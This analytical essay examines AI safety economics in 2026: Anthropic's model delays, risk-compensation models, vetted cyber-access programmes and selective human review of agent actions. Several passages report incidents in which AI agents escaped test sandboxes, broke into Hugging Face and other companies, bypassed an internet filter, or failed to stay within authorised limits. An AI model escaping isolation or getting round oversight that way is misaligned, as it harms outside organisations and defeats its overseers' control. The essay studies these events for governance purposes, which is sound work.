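Anthropic held back Claude Mythos earlier, so the effects of that delay should be easier to see. In an October post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic lost far more from this delay than it is likely to lose from the six-week one.

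The revenue figures don't show an obvious loss. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, even though the public had no access to a model of this class for most of that time. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, after Anthropic had released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Mowshowitz's explanations for the slowdown are that customers disliked several Claude Opus models, some had concerns about how Fable retained their data, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive.

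This doesn't prove that holding Mythos back did Anthropic no harm. With an earlier release, Anthropic might have grown even faster in the spring and had more customers to lose in the summer. But Amodei's claim is about a lead over other developers. It is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because they can't measure a lead in unreleased models.

The delay also gave only partial protection. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it in April. A developer can therefore lose months of sales by withholding a model and still fail to keep unauthorised users out, which is a reason to use part of the delay to improve security.

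### Weak controls also cost time

OpenAI lost time in 2026 because its controls had failed. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until August 28.

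On September 20 an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that the company also paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

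OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. On November 30, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* still listed the release as halted. Mowshowitz was already waiting for GPT-6.2 Astra when he reviewed Anthropic's prospectus, so OpenAI may replace the model instead of fixing it.

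A careful developer should therefore compare the time a control takes with the time it can expect to lose without it:

expected time saved = (reduction in the chance of a halt × length of the halt) − time the control takes

Suppose that better isolation of test agents takes one week per model and lowers the chance of a six-week halt from 30% to 10%. It saves 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 weeks on average, slightly more than the week it takes. If an accident would halt work for only two weeks, like OpenAI's pause in August, the same control saves 0.4 weeks on average, so the developer loses time by using it. These probabilities are invented, and no developer has published enough about its accidents to estimate the real ones.

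The calculation also assumes that an accident leads to a halt. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU. By Freedom Bunker's count, Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Google may well have improved its controls before these releases, but the accident did not visibly delay its products. OpenAI lost time because it chose to stop, and a developer that carries on after an accident avoids that delay, at least until a regulator or a court intervenes.

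The pauses didn't visibly hurt OpenAI's business at first either. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, which included both the Hugging Face attack and the August pause. Products already on sale can sustain a company for several months while training is paused, so the harm from OpenAI's pauses may not appear until 2027.

Weak controls can also be expensive for a company's competitors. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might develop models too quickly to protect them adequately. It also warned that a serious accident with any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not involved, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Because competitors bear part of the cost of an accident, each company has less incentive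 to be careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make a similar assumption about shared costs in their race model.

### Did Anthropic really give anything up?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead. A user on X, quoted by Freedom Bunker, accused the company of missing its schedule by six weeks and presenting this as moral restraint.

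The prospectus is some evidence against that accusation, because a company can be sued for false statements in one. Anthropic described the delay there as a choice, before the planned start date had passed. Tech Trenches accepts on similar grounds that something was postponed. But engineers often know in October that they won't be ready in November, so Anthropic could have presented a delay it already expected as a responsible choice. It could also have sincerely wanted to improve security.

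Outside evaluators could settle such questions in future. METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside Anthropic, according to Johnson. The company could tell them its planned start date beforehand and let them publish the planned and actual dates afterwards. They could also check the logs to see whether anyone used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days. This is harder than checking a date, because someone has to decide which research counts as safety work, and the same experiment can serve both safety and capability research.

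Critics also point out that Anthropic kept selling new models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's product manager, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." These releases show that the delays had not yet cost Anthropic much revenue, but they can't settle whether the pretraining delay was real, because the models had been trained before it. The hold on general releases is harder to reconcile with the launch of Fable 5.2, although the hold may apply only to stronger models that Anthropic has not announced.

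Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on November 30 and closed at $106.45, but index funds' purchases may explain the rise better than a belief among investors that the delay had no cost or was welcome. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. The timing fits this explanation fairly well, because slightly more than half of the day's rise came after early trading, when the price was $98.85 according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

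Investors also had other news to trade on. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions weekend rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had found ways to defeat encryption with AI. The share price was also volatile before the essay appeared. It had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, then recovered to about $92 by the last close before the announcement, a gain of more than 10% without any news of a longer delay. Anthropic's postponement of the training run by more than a month had also been public since October 26, so most of the delay should already have been reflected in the price.

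## Whether cheaper safety is spent on going faster

A developer that makes a safeguard cheaper or quicker can use the savings to release models sooner. Anthropic has held back some frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, so better classifiers would let it release those models sooner. Economists use the term *risk compensation* for people responding to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. For example, a driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely.

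Whether a safeguard still lowers the danger depends on a simple product:

total risk ≈ hazard per step × number of steps

Suppose a developer takes 10 risky steps a year, such as releasing a more capable model or letting an AI agent complete a task without human approval. If each step has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, the total risk for the year is about 10%. A new safeguard then halves the risk per step to 0.5%. If the developer still takes 10 steps, the annual risk falls to about 5%. With 15 steps it falls only to about 7.5%, so the extra steps cancel half of the reduction. With 20 steps the risk is about 10% again, and with more than 20 it is higher than it was before the safeguard.

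If the hazard per step falls to a fraction f of its old value, total risk falls only if the number of steps grows by less than a factor of 1/f. A safeguard that removes 90% of the hazard therefore lowers total risk unless the developer takes at least ten times as many steps. Steps can also become larger, which raises the hazard per step again. For example, a developer that trusts its monitoring might give agents access to more of its network.

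The extra steps may be worth having. A developer that takes 20 steps at 0.5% risk each gets twice as much done as before, but the total risk is the same, so nobody is better protected.

### How far a single developer would go

In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell shows that a developer may cancel out a safety improvement even if it has no competitors. His developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. S is the amount of safety work that other people have already done. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

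P = e^(−C/S)

and the developer maximises P × (C + k). Trammell measures C by its value to the developer, and sets the value of a catastrophe at zero. The constant k is how much better the developer considers life without the AI than a catastrophe.

A slightly higher C adds P to the developer's expected payoff through greater benefits, and subtracts P × (C + k)/S through greater danger. The developer stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or doesn't deploy at all if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, C always equals S, and the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety work anyone does. The formulas give these results for k = 1:

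| Safety work (S) | C without a limit | Survival without a limit on C | Survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 90% |

In the first row, the technology is so dangerous that the developer doesn't use it. Some safety work makes it worth using, and the risk rises. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly. The last column shows the same pattern. When the developer has nothing to gain from raising C further, it can't trade additional safety for anything else.

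How much a developer compensates therefore depends on how much fear of accidents is holding it back. A commenter on Trammell's post objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so safety work would make them safer. Trammell agreed that they weren't holding back much at the time, but thought there was a good chance they would do so more as AI became more powerful. Since then, Anthropic has kept Mythos from the public for months, and OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions protect people, but they also leave developers with models they could release if making them safe became easier.

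Trammell chose his survival formula for simplicity, and he thinks that in practice people usually offset only part of a safety gain. One reason is that they take time to respond, and the risk is lower until they do. A developer can also misjudge its safeguards. If k is zero and the developer always overestimates safety work by a factor of two, it chooses C = 2S and survival falls from 37% to about 14%. An error that grows as safety improves is worse, because the developer then responds to each real improvement by taking more additional risk than the improvement can cover.

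Even a developer that judges the danger correctly may launch too early, because other people bear most of the harm. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley problem" in *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023). In an invented example, the developer gains 100 from a successful launch and loses 300 in a disaster, so it launches if the chance of disaster is below 25%. Society as a whole gains 200 from a success and loses 2,000 in a disaster, so a launch is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below about 9%. Research that lowers the chance from 30% to 20% therefore leads the developer to launch when society would be better off if it didn't. If the research lowered the chance to 5%, the developer and society could both expect to gain from the launch.

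### A breakthrough that every rival knows about

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for performance. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask how the following could happen. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and they tell every company and government. Some years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

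Their model starts with a curve that shows the best performance a developer can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But more powerful systems also become less dangerous, so a developer that wants to beat its rivals may now be willing to build one. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, says competition can completely erode the benefit of the breakthrough.

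In a made-up example, a system with a performance of 50 has a 10% chance of causing a disaster before the breakthrough, and one with a performance of 100 has a 20% chance. The breakthrough halves the risk at every level of performance. A developer that was willing to accept a 10% risk can now build the system with a performance of 100, and the public is no safer. But if no developer can get beyond a performance of 60, the risk falls to 6%.

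Modeling Cooperation calls such a ceiling the performance boundary. In one of its examples, small safety improvements don't change total safety, because developers convert them into performance until they reach the boundary, and total safety rises only after that. Safety research may therefore be most useful when companies care little about safety, since they are probably at the boundary already. A somewhat careful company has more room to increase performance before reaching it. This agrees with Trammell's result for a single developer.

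Some kinds of safety research don't encourage developers to go faster, even when they are rivals. A technique that works only on less powerful systems gives nobody a reason to build more powerful ones. Trammell similarly recommends improving the safety of medium-capability systems that developers would deploy anyway. In the model, improving only the leader's safety can also reduce risk, and so can improving the follower's safety when the leader is at the boundary.

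In the model, a safety breakthrough can even raise total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the boundary itself, which would allow some compensation even by companies already at their limit.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a newer model, in which developers respond to better safety work by racing faster, and this cancels part of the safety gain. They initially devote 50% of their resources to research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If safety work became 25% more effective and they didn't speed up, the risk would fall to 63%. But they raise the research share to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Over a range of larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety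 gain.

Developers in this model can't choose how much they spend on safety. When the model fixes that share at 25%, they put the remaining 75% into research, and the risk still drops to 53.6% because they have no resources left to speed up with. Making safety work less effective can also speed up the race. When it is three quarters as effective as it was originally, developers spend 95% of their resources on research and face an 89% risk. Simple risk compensation would predict a slowdown, so the direction of the response depends on the details of the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out racing.

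### Cheaper computing power is different from cheaper safety

Developers use computing power for both safety and performance, so cheaper chips don't necessarily favour safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examine this in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* with two equations:

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

p = B·Xp^β

- Xs and Xp are the amounts of computing power that a developer spends on safety and on performance.
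- p is the performance of its AI. A developer's chance of winning is its own p divided by the sum of everyone's.
- s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. Odds of 4 mean a probability of 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.
- A and B measure how productive the developer is at safety and at performance.
- α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with the computing power spent on them.
- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

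If a developer doubles both Xs and Xp, performance rises by a factor of 2^β and the safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, this is 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). At θ = 1.5, the odds are multiplied by about 0.84, so an 80% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 77%. To double Xp without changing its odds, the developer would have to use 2.8 times as much computing power for safety. At θ = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by about 1.19, so an 80% chance rises to 83%.

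Developers also choose how to divide their computing power, and Jensen and colleagues calculate the choices that no competitor would want to change. Among identical developers, they find that more expensive computing power raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Above the threshold, developers respond to higher prices by cutting back on performance, which helps safety more than their reduced safety spending hurts it. The researchers checked this numerically for many values but did not prove it. Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier models, so we can't use the result to predict whether cheaper chips would improve safety.

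Cheaper safety means a higher A in these equations, because each unit of computing power spent on safety achieves more. We can work out its effect in a simple case with two identical developers, where α = β = 0.5, θ = 0 and the developers lose only the prize in a disaster. Each starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If A doubles and they don't change their spending, the chance rises to 88.9%. But each has a reason to cut its safety computing by about 25% and spend about 19% more on performance. If both do this, the chance rises only to 87.4%, which loses about a sixth of the gain.

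In this case, developers also do less safety work themselves, which Trammell calls "crowding out". He reserves the term "risk compensation" for increases in capability or deployment. Regulation can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the creator of a general-purpose AI and a company that adapts it for a particular field. A weak safety rule that covers only the second company can make the final product less safe, plausibly because the creator leaves more of the safety work to the company legally required to do it.

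Jensen's summary of the research, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks it is probably much better to offer cheaper computing power only to developers that pass a safety audit. This discount gives developers a reason to maintain safety spending they would otherwise cut.

### Spending a fixed budget or accepting a fixed risk

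All these models assume that developers weigh safety against other goals consistently. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two situations where this assumption is reasonable and a third where it isn't.

In the first situation, the developer shares the values of people who worry about AI risk but is in a hurry, perhaps because it thinks a rival catching up would be disastrous. It will adopt whichever safeguards remove the most risk for their cost. If safety becomes cheaper, the developer may well go faster, and this could even reduce the total danger if its lead prevents a catastrophe that the rival would have caused. This argument depends on how well the developer judges its rival, and developers have an obvious interest in believing the argument.

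In the second, the developer cares less about safety but has to satisfy people who care more. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit unless it adopts certain safeguards. Redwood Research expects the most efficient bargain to let the employees choose the changes, up to a total burden the developer accepts. Suppose the employees can get the developer to accept a 10% slowdown, and one monitoring system uses up all of it. If research reduces that system's slowdown to 2%, the employees can ask for other safeguards that slow development by 8%. All the time saved then goes into protection, as long as the employees keep asking.

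When safety gets cheaper, a developer with a fixed safety budget becomes safer, while one that accepts a fixed level of risk goes faster. Anthropic behaves partly like each. It plans to release its delayed models when the classifiers are good enough, which resembles accepting a fixed level of risk. It has also moved staff to safety and security projects, and cheaper methods would let those staff accomplish more if Anthropic kept them there.

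The model does not hold in the third situation, when a developer responds to pressure from people whose priorities differ from safety researchers', such as regulators, the public or poorly informed employees. The developer then adopts whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. It may adopt an expensive safeguard because outsiders can easily check it, and leave a cheap and effective one unused because nobody has asked for it. Redwood Research considers it plausible that this situation matters more than the simple bargain with employees. Lowering the cost of a good safeguard would then do little to get it adopted unless someone also demanded it.

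Under a legal limit on risk, a developer would have to look for the most efficient safeguards to stay below it. But as with any fixed level of risk, a developer at the limit could use every later safety gain to go faster. Redwood Research thinks such a law is unlikely.

### Safeguards that only careful developers adopt

Some supporters of regulation have a different worry about safety research, which is that without a law, only careful developers would adopt the safeguards researchers discover. Those developers would slow down and fall behind. The leaders would attract more investment and have better AI to help with their research, so their lead would grow. The most capable developer would then be a reckless one, and the world would be in more danger than if researchers had found fewer safeguards.

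METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's own use of AI, which gives some support to the claim that leads grow. But the leading American developers are still close together by Amodei's estimate, although their safety policies have differed for years. Redwood Research points out that advances spread between companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. This spread makes it harder for a reckless developer to get far ahead.

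New safety practices also probably spread beyond careful developers, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in writing safety frameworks before any law required it. But companies are less likely to copy an expensive practice.

The weakest step is the assumption that more safety research slows careful developers down. Research does slow them down when it discovers a danger that takes a long time to test for. In the earlier example of an eight-week lead, if researchers found that the three-week test had to take five weeks, the lead would be gone by the second release instead of the third. But research that shortens the test speeds them up, and a safeguard that needs as little compute as Anthropic's newest classifiers could hardly make a developer lose a race.

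The argument therefore supports requiring expensive safeguards by law, but it gives little reason to do less research on making them cheaper. It also conflicts with the worry about risk compensation, because a careful developer that spends its savings on speed is less likely to fall behind reckless rivals.

### What researchers have measured

No one appears to have directly measured risk compensation by AI developers. Trammell knew of no such measurement for AI or any other existential risk. Developers have sped up for many other reasons, including their use of AI in research, so it would be hard to tell how much of the speedup came from cheaper safeguards.

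The AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han offers very rough, indirect evidence, because different groups played the same game with different levels of danger. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum chance of a setback was 60% or 90%, so those in the safer game did not offset the lower danger by taking more risks. A winner with an average record had a setback risk of about 34% in the 60% game and 50% in the 90% game.

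The 10% group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other groups, which gives a risk of about 6.4%. If it had behaved like them, the risk would have been 5.6%. The extra 0.8 percentage points are tiny compared with the fall from 34%, and may only reflect differences between the participants. But the game limited how much players could offset the safety gain, because even choosing Unsafe every time could not raise the risk above 10%. A real developer can respond to a safer technology by building a much more powerful system.

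Road safety has a longer history of research. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell notes that many later studies of cars and other fields, including some follow-ups to Peltzman's work, found little or no offset. He doesn't rule out the effect, because drivers would surely be more careful if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests, and they may take years to notice that their cars have become safer.

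*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an official US estimate that seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year for four decades. This is good evidence that a safety measure can greatly reduce harm without making a technology less useful. But the estimate doesn't measure how many additional accidents drivers had because they felt safer, so we can't use it to calculate how much of the benefit those accidents offset.

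Trammell considers the evidence for a large effect especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock car racing series. He thinks this is because going slightly faster often makes a racing driver much more likely to win, while it saves an ordinary driver only a few minutes. AI developers in a close race are more like the racing drivers. A racing driver who crashes may die, though, whereas an AI company may expect other people to suffer most of the harm from its accidents. The comparison suggests that developers could compensate more than ordinary drivers do, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

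Claude Fable 5's strict filters reduced the danger from each user, but also let Anthropic offer hacking abilities like those of Mythos to many more users. If access grew a thousandfold and new users were as likely to attempt an attack as the old ones, the filters would have to prevent more than 99.9% of the harm per user to reduce total harm. Members of the public are probably more likely to misuse a model than users Anthropic has checked, so the filters would have to prevent an even larger share.

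## Strict controls only for the riskiest users and tasks

If a hospital's security engineer and a criminal ask an AI model the same question, a filter that checks only the question must allow both or block both. A developer can treat them differently by also checking who is asking. Similarly, an organisation that uses AI agents can let them do harmless work freely and have employees approve the dangerous steps. Strict controls then slow down few users and tasks, but protection depends on sorting them correctly.

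### One model with two levels of safeguards

*Vetted access* means giving screened users capabilities that the public version of a model withholds. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, after the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and over 40 other organisations could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

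In September Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different filters. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains what each allows. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in a program. But its filters send a request to a weaker Opus model if the user asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), a penetration test (a simulated attack, normally with the owner's permission) or a scan of a program without its source code. Vetted users can use Mythos 5.1 for this work. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which follow the same pattern.

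Programmers who use Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters than with Fable 5. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to letting the public search for flaws. The drop therefore reflects both a more accurate filter and a looser rule, and Anthropic doesn't say how much each contributed.

Anthropic also adjusts its filters to what a model can do. SecurityWeek reports that the company avoided training Claude Opus 5 directly on hacking tasks and expected that model's filters to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Public users still can't get Opus 5 to write exploits or run penetration tests.

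OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels above the public one. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as investigating a break-in, and Daybreak Red is for teams that test defences by attacking them. The help pages of OpenAI set out how the rules vary with the model:

| Access | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Specialised hacking models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
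| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Daybreak customers got it first, on September 3. Blue users can use Astra, but it refuses them as much as it refuses the public. OpenAI says it is working on changing this. Meanwhile, it has applied the same restriction to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so Blue users get the least help from the newest models.

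Even on an older model, Blue access makes little difference to the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for the public and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which only Red users can get, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. The test leaves out routine defensive work, where Blue access should help more.

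### Application, checks and withdrawal

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels since October 6. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these conditions:

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
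| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and describe their security work. A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs professional recognition, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A firm without such recognition can still qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it employs two certified testers and it can document recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

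OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Even approved users get the standard safeguards until they switch Daybreak on, at least with the newer models. An engineer who uses the same account to write a report and test an exploit can therefore use the looser rules only for the exploit.

Both companies continue to check users after admitting them. Anthropic normally retains their data so that it can detect misuse, and people review what its automatic monitors flag. But some customers in the programme are exempt from data retention. Anthropic is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where by default the customer does any human review. Review by the customer could expose a stolen account or a dishonest employee, but it is a weak check on a dishonest organisation.

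Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its rules. It can do this because the model runs only on computers operated by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Withdrawing access can't undo an attack, though, and the user will still know about any flaw the model has already found for them.

### Wrong admissions and stolen accounts

An attacker who passes the checks gains far more than one who meets the public filter. Suppose that 10,000 people apply to a programme and 20 of them are attackers. The checks reject 95% of the attackers and 3% of the defenders, so one attacker gets in and about 300 defenders don't. Each attacker then makes 100 dangerous requests. If we borrow OpenAI's completion rates of 1.5% and 95%, the model completes

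(1 × 95) + (19 × 1.5) ≈ 124

dangerous requests. If nobody had special access, it would complete 30. The one admitted attacker accounts for about three quarters of the total.

Monitoring lowers the total considerably, to about 49 if the developer notices the admitted attacker after 20 requests and withdraws access. That is still more than 30, so vetted access is justified only if the roughly 9,700 admitted defenders prevent more damage than the extra requests cause. This is plausible, since one repaired flaw in a widely used program protects everyone who installs the update, but neither company has published figures that would settle the question.

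Vetting also doesn't stop someone else from later taking over an approved account. To reduce this risk, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in at its two higher levels and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on December 15. Until then, Defense Access users who connect their software to Claude with a digital key must replace the key at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key is useful.

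The risk of account theft grows with the number of users. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 50 accounts has about a 5% chance of at least one theft, and one with 1,000 accounts has a 63% chance. Small programmes can still be breached. The unauthorised group that Freedom Bunker reported got into Mythos Preview when only about 50 organisations had permission to use it.

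### Defenders who can't get in

A small programme leaves out many people who need protection. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest level at either company, but not for the levels that cover exploit development. A new testing firm with skilled staff may still lack a year-old registration.

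Access can also depend on location. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to some US organisations. US export controls made its predecessor, Mythos 5, unavailable for a time, so a defender can lose a tool without doing anything wrong. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company then restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* adds that the company considers the risk that someone could divert an applicant's access or force the applicant to share it, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

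Decisions about who gets access affect competition among security companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power for AI companies, which now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a scanner that runs on Mythos and suggests repairs, so it may compete with firms whose applications for access it judges.

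The scanner lets companies benefit from Mythos without access to its restricted functions. In a managed service, a vetted firm's staff operate the model and the customer receives only the finished work. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow this, and OpenAI describes the partner's staff as "hands-on-keyboard". A small hospital could hire such a firm without applying to either programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for groups whose work includes repairing open-source software, which many small organisations depend on.

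### How long before everyone has the same capability?

Vetted access gives defenders a head start, which ends when an open-weight model becomes as capable as the restricted one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

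The estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out how a program functions, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

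AISI considers the network test weaker evidence, because it has fewer such networks than separate tasks. The simulated networks also had no defenders to respond to the attack, so the results can't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

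The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at the time. The model refused none of the hacking tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. But the estimate suggests how much of defenders' head start a slow admission process can use up. Project Glasswing began on April 7, but individual defenders could not apply for a Mythos model until October 6, six months later, when most or all of the head start may have gone. Until then, Anthropic's programme offered them only weaker models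 with reduced filters.

The lag also affects how long a restriction is worth keeping. By the marginal-risk argument, a restriction prevents little extra harm once attackers can download an equally capable model. OpenAI's rules partly follow this logic, because Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol but not from Astra. Before relaxing a restriction, a developer would need evidence that the downloadable model is as dangerous as the restricted one.

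### Human approval for only some of an agent's actions

Organisations can apply the same idea to AI agents' work. An agent might edit files and run tests freely in a *sandbox*, an environment without access to live systems, where staff can restore anything it damages. But it would need a person's approval to delete customer records, send money or publish software, because these actions are hard or impossible to undo.

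Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and an employee needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes about 33 hours, or a full day's work for four people. Reviewing only the riskiest 50 takes 1 hour and 40 minutes. A competitor that reviews nothing would then save less than two hours a day, so the company has much less reason to stop reviewing them.

Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 actions would do serious damage, and that an attentive reviewer recognises and stops 90% of the dangerous actions they see. The number that go ahead is

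10 × (1 − share sent to a reviewer × share the reviewer stops)

| What the company reviews | Hours a day | Dangerous actions reviewed | Dangerous actions that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000, with attentive reviewers | 33.3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| All 1,000, with tired reviewers who stop 60% | 33.3 | 10 | 4.0 |
| The riskiest 50, sorted perfectly | 1.7 | 10 | 1.0 |
| The riskiest 50, with 2 dangerous actions misclassified | 1.7 | 8 | 2.8 |
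| The riskiest 50, with 5 dangerous actions misclassified | 1.7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 50 chosen at random | 1.7 | 0.5 | 9.6 |

In this example, two mistakes in 1,000 nearly triple the number of dangerous actions that go ahead. The company could send 150 actions to reviewers instead of 50, which would take five hours. If the extra 100 included the two misclassified actions, the number of dangerous actions that go ahead would return to 1.

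Selective review can still be safer than reviewing everything, because people who approve harmless actions all day stop paying attention. With the figures in the table, selective review catches more dangerous actions than full review as long as the company sends more than two thirds of the dangerous actions to reviewers. This assumes that reviewers stay attentive when they have only 50 decisions to make, which an organisation would have to check.

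Sorting is safest when it depends on what an action can damage. An agent may rarely make mistakes when transferring money, but a mistake would be expensive, so a person should still approve the transfer. In a sandbox, even frequent mistakes may be acceptable, but only if the sandbox works. OpenAI's did not when its agents broke into Hugging Face. When isolation fails, actions classed as harmless can all become dangerous at once, so the classification errors are not independent, unlike those in the table.

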